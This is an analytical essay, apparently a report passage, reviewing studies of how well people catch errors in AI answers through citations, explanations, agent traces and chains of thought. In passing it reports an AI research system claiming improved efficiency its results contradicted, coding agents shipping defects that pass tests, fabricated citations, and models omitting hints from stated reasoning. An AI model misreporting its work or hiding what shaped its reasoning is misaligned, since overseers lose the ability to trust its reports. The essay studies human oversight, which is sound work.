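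A report on customer experience and AI agents, published by the consulting firm KPMG in October 2025, is a recent example. In June 2026, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, by GPTZero, a company that offers a tool for detecting hallucinated references, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 roughly matched a real source but had paraphrased titles or made-up details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

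GPTZero also rated how well 33 of the likely sources supported the report's claims. It judged that 14 did not support them and 7 supported them only partly. For a claim about AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company, for instance, KPMG seems to have cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but according to The Decoder, the Financial Times verified the errors. In *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* (2026), The Indian Express reported that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had called the claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. KPMG withdrew the report and said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources. GPTZero inferred AI involvement from the pattern of errors, and the AI Incident Database, in *Incident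 1563* (2026), describes the extent of that involvement as unconfirmed.

The references helped by giving GPTZero something definite to test, but some errors could be found without them. The organisations named in the report could deny its claims from their own knowledge, and GPTZero found false statements about an Emirates chatbot in a passage without footnotes. KPMG's citations lacked web addresses, which made them slow to trace. A working link beside each claim would have made the investigation easier.

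The errors were exposed more than seven months after the report was published. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems repeat errors from reports they consider credible. Withdrawing the original report doesn't correct the errors that others have already repeated.

Fabricated citations can also be discovered late, even after experts have had a chance to check them. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although three or more reviewers had reviewed each paper. Someone reading a published paper may assume that the reviewers checked the references, while the reviewers concentrate on the methods and results. The optimist's calculation leaves this out because it assumes that readers decide independently whether to check.

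Citations are more likely to be checked in court, as they were in the New York attorney's brief, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check them. But most AI answers have only one reader, so if the council member doesn't open report A, a rival or journalist probably won't either.

These cases also can't show how many errors have gone unnoticed. According to Fortune, GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases to confirm that a cited paper exists. GPTZero says the tool is more than 99% accurate. A real paper with a correct title would pass that test even if it didn't support the sentence that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* found that unsupported claims were far more common than broken links in AI answers, so the public cases probably overrepresent the errors that are easiest to detect.

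Even for one kind of error, the number exposed depends on how many exist and what share checkers find. If checkers found 90% of the flawed NeurIPS papers, the 53 they found would mean there were about 59 in total, or 530 if they found only 10%. Estimating that share would require checking a random sample of papers in full, or planting known errors and counting how many the usual checks find.

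## Whether readers who look at the evidence catch the errors

Researchers have to know where the errors are to count the ones readers miss, so they usually plant them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, mixed wrong answers into tables of AI answers and asked 162 members of the public to mark each answer correct or incorrect. They discarded responses from participants who hadn't opened the evidence, so the results describe only people who looked at it, whereas most users of AI search leave the sources closed.

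### Evidence and verdicts

For each of three general-interest articles about threatened animals, a language model filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. All its answers were right, so the researchers had it write a second set that was plausible but wrong, and edited those to match the right ones in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

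One group of participants could open the full article. A second could open the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as closest in wording to the answer. A third could open an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead produced an explanation of why the answer was wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
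|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that participants caught and *h* the share of right answers that they accepted. With 30% of answers wrong:

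accepted = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − d)

correct = 0.7h + 0.3d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *h* and lets us solve for *d*. For the explanation group, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *d* is about 0.40.

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the explanation saved 20 seconds per answer. But the explanation group did well mainly by accepting nearly every answer, which works when most answers are right. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and participants had behaved in the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% while still missing six errors in ten. The full-article group would have scored 90% and the passages group 84%.

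Averaging the last two rows of the table gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On that measure, people scored about 82% with either the full article or the passages, and about 69% with the explanation. People who used the passages did as well as those who used the article and were considerably faster, but they rejected more right answers.

Participants in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. Those who read explanations reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read the article and 4.3 among those who read the passages), even though all three groups saw answers from the same set. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that machines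 usually help when they gather information for a person and create new risks when they also recommend a decision.

This was a harsh test of AI explanations. The model had instructions to defend the answer, while participants read that "a different AI" would check it and say whether it was correct. A checker with neutral instructions might have caught more errors. But an ordinary chatbot also writes reasons for an answer it has already given, which brings the test closer to normal use. The participants also had little at stake, and a professional responsible for the table might read more sceptically.

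Si, Goyal and colleagues had found the same contrast earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs.

| | Claim only | Ten passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
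|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Time per claim | Not compared here | 2.53 minutes | 1.01 minutes |

People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help at all. The passages did not mislead them, but raised accuracy on those claims only to 54%, little better than guessing. The evidence was probably hard to interpret or incomplete, since ChatGPT had failed on these claims with the same passages. Overall, the passages contained every sentence needed to verify the claim in only 81.5% of cases.

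Si and colleagues also tried two compromises. One showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side. The other showed the passages with an explanation that cited them by number, which is the closest of their formats to a cited answer. Both reduced agreement with wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but people in Irons and colleagues' experiment made much the same mistake three years later.

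### Facts and syntheses

The kind of answer also affected whether readers caught the errors. Irons and colleagues compared two simple fields, the study's location and the technology it used, with three that required a list or a summary. In one article, about a study of the capercaillie (a large grouse) in Scotland, the planted wrong location was Alberta, Canada, an error that a reader who finds the right paragraph can spot in seconds.

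The main finding takes more work to check. According to the article, feeding predators carrion reduced nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version claimed a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To reject it, a reader has to find the real result and conclude that the false one doesn't appear elsewhere in the article.

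For simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. People with explanations accepted far more of the lists and summaries than the other two groups, and people with passages accepted the fewest. The researchers suggest that people with passages may have rejected an answer when they couldn't find all of it there.

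These comparisons were exploratory and need repeating, but the pattern makes sense. The search program chose paragraphs that resembled the answer, which works well for a place name, but a summary may depend on several paragraphs that use different words. The council member could check her figure of 84 buses against a short extract from report A. But to check that the town would save money over ten years, she would need the purchase price, the mileage and the financing, and no extract from A or B would show that they were missing.

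Readers might catch more errors if they checked each claim in a complicated answer separately. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI answer into claims, matches them to claims and evidence in scientific papers, and marks those that are unsupported. They compared it with a simpler interface that showed the source text when users clicked highlighted parts of the answer. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers had to improve two AI-written drafts of about 300 words using four papers on Mars missions.

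Participants trusted the language model less with the new interface, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 for the simpler version. But they edited the drafts by about the same amount with both, and they found the new interface harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow to respond.

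Martin-Boyle and colleagues treat the amount of editing as a measure of reliance:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / words in the longer text)

The score excludes common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing, and the averages were 0.73 for the simpler interface and 0.75 for the new one. The score measures how much people rewrote, not how many errors they caught. In a draft with 150 counted words, correcting the only important false number would lower the score by less than 0.01, while polishing the style could lower it much more. A participant could also check every claim, find the draft accurate and leave it unchanged, which would give a score of 1. The study shows that scepticism doesn't automatically lead to rewriting, but it can't show whether the interface helped people find mistakes.

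The complaints about time suggest that readers of long answers may benefit more from advice on where to look than from extra evidence. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that picks out doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. When the amount of checking was limited, 18 participants verified answers more efficiently with this tool than with simple confidence markers, and reported a lower workload. The study is small, and such a tool can also direct people away from errors.

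### Wrong answers with citations that seem to support them

Crowdworkers may know nothing about grouse, so a specialist might be expected to do better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. The system, CORA, retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

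1. The physician answered without help.
2. CORA's answer appeared with its cited passages. The physician rated each passage as supporting that answer or not supporting it, regardless of whether the answer seemed correct.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. A calculation from the published counts shows that the benefit came entirely from questions that CORA got right.

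| | Decisions | Right before seeing CORA | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA was right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA was wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

These changes are similar to those Si and colleagues found with ChatGPT's explanations, although the physicians had far more expertise and also had the source passages on screen.

To see when physicians gave way, Chanda and colleagues used two measures from earlier research on reliance. Each covers only decisions in which the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

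relative AI reliance = switched to the AI's answer / (physician wrong at first, AI right)

relative self-reliance = kept own answer / (physician right at first, AI wrong)

A physician who always deferred to the system would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. An ideal user would score 100% on both. These physicians averaged 64.3% and 64.6%, but the results differed greatly depending on how they had rated the citations.

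| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always kept their own correct answer when no citation seemed to support a wrong one, but they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when at least one citation did. The abstract describes resistance to wrong answers as falling from 92% to 34.8%, but these figures come from different decisions, so they don't show the same physicians changing their behaviour.

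The comparison is also observational. Chanda and colleagues used ratings that the physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer, rather than assigning supportive or unsupportive citations at random. A physician who was unsure of her diagnosis might be more likely than a certain one both to read an ambiguous passage generously and to switch. Doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch, and the citation might have had little effect. Some questions may also have had a wrong option that was unusually plausible both to physicians and in light of the textbook.

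The cells are also small. The 95% confidence intervals for self-reliance are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so there is very probably some association, but its size is uncertain.

The paper argues that when CORA was wrong, "no cited source could have truly supported it". A source can support a wrong answer, though, because guidelines and textbooks can be out of date or disagree with an exam's answer key. For most of these questions, the physicians probably read too much into a passage on the right topic. But nobody besides the physicians assessed what the passages supported, so the study can't show whether they misread a passage or accurately read a source that supported the wrong answer. More careful reading would prevent only the misreadings.

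CORA's answers were generally more likely to be right when their citations seemed to support them, so it makes sense to favour such answers. Three physicians had rated the citations for 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support and 65.8% of those where a majority did not. It was right in 87.5% of the decisions overall, so a physician who always copied it would have beaten the 82.6% that physicians averaged with its help. They deferred to CORA too little if the aim was to answer as many questions correctly as possible, but too much if it was to catch CORA's mistakes.

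The two reliance measures leave out the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. The counts imply that none of these ended in the right answer, because all 110 corrections happened when CORA was right. In this study, then, the citations never helped a physician correct an error she shared with CORA. The passages may not have contained enough to identify the correct option, since CORA had also failed with them.

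Chanda and colleagues recommend testing designs that require an explicit check before a user changes an answer. Their own procedure was already close to this, since it highlighted the relevant sentences and physicians had to rate every passage before revising an answer. A required check probably needs to include a harder question than whether the passage supports the answer, such as whether it also rules out the physician's original choice.

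### Whether adding sources helps or harms

CORA's results can't show whether the citations did harm, because no group saw its answers without them. Physicians might have switched even more often if the answers had no citations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, made that comparison, though not with physicians. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

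| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Showing sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both.

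The last row is the most relevant to commercial products, which usually give an explanation with links. People who saw that combination accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as people who saw a bare answer. Adding links seems to roughly cancel the harm that the explanation causes, but it doesn't make readers good at catching errors.

These results and CORA's could both be right if a wrong answer does considerable harm and sources remove part of it. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, and found less false reliance when sources were included. Chanda and colleagues compared physicians before and after they saw an answer with sources, and found false reliance even with the sources present.

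The quality of the sources differed as well. Theta's links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, so a careful reader would often have found that they contradicted a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues stress that irrelevant or invented sources might not help and could do harm. CORA's passages seemed to support its answer in nearly half of the cases where CORA was wrong and a physician was right. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the content of the citation independently, and include a group that sees no citations. Chanda and colleagues propose such a study.

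Even with accurate sources, participants usually failed to correct a wrong AI answer. They opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI's answer was wrong, they ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they hadn't.

Participants chose whether to click, so the 13-point difference may partly reflect what kind of people clicked. Those who clicked also may not have found the relevant sentence. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on tasks where they opened a source, and they had up to three pages to search. Sources also raised confidence, even when Theta was wrong, from an average of 4.92 out of 7 with a bare answer to 5.43 with links.

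The 37% here looks much worse than the 81% of planted errors that people caught with three passages in Irons and colleagues' CSIRO study. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. In the CSIRO study, the article defined what counted as correct, the passages were short, and the topics were unfamiliar but not deceptive. Theta's users had to search whole web pages on questions where their intuition suggested the wrong answer. The council member's position is closer to that of the CSIRO participants when she checks a number in report A, and closer to that of Theta's users when she believes a common misconception and the answer agrees with her.

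Results were more encouraging in a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, in which sixteen people worked on questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud and could ask it for sources. In one task, ChatGPT had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before, and it assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected the error. Participants checked sources in 30 instances and still ended with ChatGPT's wrong answer in only 4, though the 30 include instances in which ChatGPT was right.

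### Explanations that expose their own errors

Readers can sometimes catch an error without opening any source, because the explanation contradicts the answer. When Theta was asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, its answer was yes. But its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

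Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. Participants still agreed with the answer in 69.7% of those cases, even though the explanation disproved it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The lower rate may be a sign that some participants noticed the contradictions, but the researchers did not plant them, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

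Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without its explanation, and a rater then judges it with the explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups and calculate how often the second judgment is correct in each:

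- *v*₁: the answer was right and the first judgment accepted it.
- *v*₂: the answer was right but the first judgment rejected it.
- *v*₃: the answer was wrong and the first judgment rejected it.
- *v*₄: the answer was wrong but the first judgment accepted it.

The score is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer after reading its explanation. The rater's ordinary accuracy is 90%, but v_bal is 0.5, the same as guessing, because *v*₁ and *v*₂ are 1 while *v*₃ and *v*₄ are 0. Weighting the four groups equally prevents the mistake that readers could make by looking only at overall accuracy in the CSIRO results. The second and third groups roughly match the two reliance measures in the CORA study. Those measures leave out the fourth group, in which the reader has already accepted a wrong answer and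 needs something to change her mind.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152. That is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but they evidently didn't help much. The students could probably solve many of the problems themselves, whereas a reader of a long research report usually can't work out the answers independently.

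For the larger experiments, the researchers used three language models as raters instead of people, having found that the models agreed moderately with the students. Training improved the accuracy of two small models by up to 56 percentage points on one set of problems, but v_bal hardly changed. Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers.

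One possible reason is training on people's preferences between answers. After one model went through this training, raters who read its explanations caught 60.2% of the errors they had initially missed, down from 71.7% on the same problems before the training. The researchers suggest that such training makes explanations for wrong answers more fluent, which removes signs of error. But stronger models also tend to fail on harder questions, where errors are harder to see. Dividing the answers by the rater's first judgment only partly accounts for this difference in difficulty.

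Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style gave inconsistent results. The methods that worked added information from elsewhere. For mathematics, comparing an explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

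These experiments tested explanations without citations, but they show an exception to the lesson that evidence helps and verdicts harm. Marking a claim as false is a machine's verdict, but it helped because the checker had better information and could contradict the answer, whereas the CSIRO explanations mostly supported it. The raters were language models in both cases, and people might assume that an unmarked claim is correct. If the checker marked the figure of 84 buses but missed an error in the running costs, the council member could easily spend her time on the wrong report.

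## Inferences, judgments and omissions that no source covers

The council member could read reports A and B carefully and still approve a bad plan. She could confirm the 84 diesel buses and the two running costs behind the saving of $0.30 a mile. But she couldn't look up the claim that the town will save money over ten years, or the recommendation to switch within five, because neither is in the reports. Checking the citations also wouldn't tell her that electric buses lose range in winter, because the answer doesn't mention it and so has no citation for it.

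Critics of the optimistic case build on this pattern, arguing that citations let people check what sources state, but a decision often depends on what the system concluded from the sources, how it weighed them and what it left out. A system could therefore cite sources perfectly and still leave the part of its answer that people act on unchecked. Even for the 84 buses, a citation shows what could justify the claim but not why the model made it, since a model can attach a matching source to something it already had in memory. The problem also affects a lot of ordinary use, since fewer than one in five of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected were factual look-ups.

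Uncited conclusions often depend on cited facts, so critics can overstate their case. If diesel buses cost $0.65 a mile instead of $0.90, the saving shrinks to $0.05 a mile and the ten-year claim probably fails. Checking the cited facts can refute a conclusion in this way, but it can't confirm one.

### Well-cited answers that take one side

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether public AI products leave out one side of a contested subject. In August 2025, they asked nine systems 303 questions, of which 168 were leading questions about contested subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labelled them as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for that view and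 one against it.

The researchers also had a language model compare every statement with every source the answer listed. They counted a relevant statement as unsupported if none of the sources backed it. These are the results for the five deep research modes, with the last column calculated from the published averages:

| Product | One-sided answers to debate questions | Unsupported statements | Relevant statements per answer |
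|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | About 124 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | About 24 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | About 7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | About 3 |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | About 5 |

GPT-5's results help the critics' argument most. Its statements were by far the best supported, yet it took one side on more than half of the debate questions. One opposing statement in a very long answer would have been enough to pass. It also gave one-sided answers when the researchers asked about the same debate from opposite directions. Most public debates have sources for both sides, so two opposite answers can each be well cited.

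The exact percentages deserve less weight. The language model's judgments of support agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples), and the researchers excluded the roughly 15% of pages their software couldn't open. The software also classed nearly 90% of the statements in Gemini's answers as irrelevant to the question, which seems too high for a research product. An answer with only three relevant statements can easily be one-sided. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile, because 58% of its citations supported their statements but only 2.5% of its relevant statements had support from any listed source. Also, someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels is, in a sense, asking for one side.

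One-sidedness is also easier to detect than most omissions. The auditors knew that each debate had another side, so they could use a program to check for it. A program could detect that the bus answer omits winter range only if something first indicated that winter range matters.

### How many errors citation checks can reach

A small calculation shows what these gaps mean for readers who check citations. Suppose a long report on the town's buses contains 20 errors. Twelve are in cited claims, and the other eight are in uncited inferences, judgments and omissions. A reader opens a quarter of the citations, chosen at random, and spots 80% of the errors she checks. On average, she catches:

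12 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 2.4

Any one reader therefore has a 20% chance of catching a given error in a cited claim, and an 80% chance of missing it. If *n* readers work independently, the average number of errors that at least one of them catches is:

12 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Five readers together catch about 8 of the 20 errors, and twenty readers catch nearly 12. Adding more readers cannot raise the total above 12, because the other 8 errors have no citation to open.

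The formula assumes that readers choose their citations independently, and that an error one reader has missed is no harder for the next reader to spot. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If all the readers opened the same quarter of the citations, perhaps because those came first, they would catch about three errors no matter how many readers there were. Some errors in cited claims are also harder to spot than others, and in the CSIRO study people found synthesised answers harder to check than simple facts.

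The limit of 12 also applies only to errors that people find by comparing a claim with its source. A council member who has run a bus depot in January may think of winter range on their own, and a reader may notice that two statements contradict each other. Citations do little to help these readers, who are using their own knowledge or logic.

Optimists have several replies, and most of them amount to bringing some of the other eight errors within a reader's reach.

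### Splitting an inference into steps

The claim that the town would save money over ten years is hard to check as a single sentence, but it follows from a short calculation:

net saving per bus = (saving per mile × miles per year × 10) − extra purchase price

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each bus runs 30,000 miles a year and an electric bus costs $300,000 more than a diesel one. Running costs fall by $0.30 × 30,000 × 10, or $90,000, over the ten years. The town therefore loses $210,000 on each bus, and the system's inference is wrong even though all its cited facts are right.

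A system that had to write out this calculation and cite a source for each input would have needed a mileage and a purchase price. If it couldn't find them, the reader would see two inputs without citations, which would show her where the reasoning was unsupported.

However, more steps usually mean more citations to check. Suppose splitting lets readers find four of the eight uncited errors by checking citations, but doubles the number of citations. If each reader still has time to open only as many as before, she now checks an eighth of them instead of a quarter.

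| Independent readers | Errors caught before splitting | Errors caught after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

On these assumptions, splitting helps a large audit but leaves a single reader worse off. She would benefit only if the smaller steps were much quicker to check, or if she could tell which ones mattered most.

Computers can do some of this checking. A program can easily rerun the arithmetic, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. Someone still has to decide whether the calculation or proof matches the real question. The two running costs being compared may not cover the same things, and a proof assistant can accept a valid proof of a theorem slightly different from the one its user intended.

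The most developed proposal for making the steps visible is *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026). It argues that research agents should produce reports that people can audit claim by claim, with much less effort than it took to generate them. The proposed agent would record a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and final claims. Each link would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links would also have a score for how strongly one item entails the next. A reader could trace any claim back to its sources.

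They propose four measures of how auditable a report is. Applying them to the bus answer exposes some difficulties:

| Measure | What it counts | The bus answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | At least 2 of 4; the ten-year claim might count as a third |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim | 1 of 3 |
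| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the system reports | No conflicts to report |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Unknown until someone times it |

Coverage is uncertain because the formula doesn't specify what makes a path complete. The graph could contain every link from A and B, through the saving per mile, to the ten-year claim, and still omit the purchase price. Soundness is low because the formula tests each source separately, so the saving of $0.30 counts as two failures even if the calculation is correct.

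The third measure comes closest to covering omissions, but it would miss the loss of range in winter. It counts only sources the system retrieved, so report C wouldn't count if the system had never found it. Even if the system had read C, the measure would still miss the omission, because nothing in C contradicts A or B. The loss of range matters to the decision but doesn't conflict with any statement about cost per mile.

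Rasheed and colleagues base their argument partly on failures of The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers. In one project, its goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet its paper claimed improved training efficiency. Independent evaluators had to spend hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened. The logs recorded what the system had run, but not why it had treated higher accuracy as a success when the goal was to reduce computation.

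A graph linking the goal to the measurements would probably have made this mistake easier to find, though it may not have explained why the model made it. Rasheed and colleagues attribute the missing explanation to the interpretation having taken place in the model's internal activations. But if the same model writes the graph's reasoning steps, those steps are also output from that process and, like a citation, could be a justification produced afterwards.

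The proposal also lacks direct evidence. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with a constructed example in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1, soundness from 0.25 to 1 and contradiction transparency from 0 to 1. They report no experiment with a working system and no test of whether the graphs help people find errors. Audit effort, the measure most important to their argument, most needs such a test.

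### Showing what the agent did

Many agents already show users a trace, a record of their searches, page visits and other actions, often with screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents while they work. If the council member thought to check, she could use a trace to see whether the system had opened report C.

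In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with such traces. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task in the first study, much like the bus calculation, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Participants found the full trace long and repetitive.

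In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive.

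Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable or because they could see evidence for the answer. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and made a comparison without showing that it read the wrong row. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. Of the three designs, the list was the most direct attempt to show what the agent had not done.

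The researchers then built an interface that combined the list with the full trace, and tested it against the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Each participant judged four answers with each interface, so the difference in accuracy comes to two judgments out of 48. The time saved is more promising and the rise in misplaced confidence is a concern, but both effects are uncertain with so few participants. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand. Where the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the interface showed it as complete with a green check mark, which may have reassured people.

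Participants often rechecked sums, where they could be sure of the answer, and missed errors elsewhere in the process. One said of the agent's search for information, "I can't really check that." Omissions are usually harder to check than the facts an agent found, because confirming that nothing relevant is missing means searching again.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people even more to inspect. They asked 36 participants to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. Participants had the complete code and could run it, edit it or question the agent, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

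The researchers traced where the checking went wrong:

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between general checking and checking for a specific problem. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with refunds. Similarly, someone checking the bus answer has to ask what could go wrong with an electric bus before any trace will help her.

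In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Showing people more evidence doesn't solve that problem. Experience may help, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners only 17%.

People also improved with practice, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They targeted their checks better in the second half but didn't check more often. This is the most encouraging result for oversight in either study, though real users rarely get a report on the errors they missed.

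Both sets of experiments used low-stakes tasks that the researchers had chosen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. A programmer whose own product might fail would probably check more carefully, but she would also have much more code to read and no researcher waiting for her verdict. The two studies can't establish error rates for real work, but they make it doubtful that showing people a complete record is enough.

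### Reading the model's stated reasoning

A trace records actions, whereas a chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. If that text reliably showed how the model reached its conclusion, a reader could look there for the missing purchase price. She might even find a line about winter range and the decision to leave it out.

Researchers often test whether chains of thought are reliable in this sense by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as an answer that the user seems to favour. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

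Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These rates are considerably higher than the earlier ones, and they show that low faithfulness isn't inevitable. But they also depend on how the responses are classified, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

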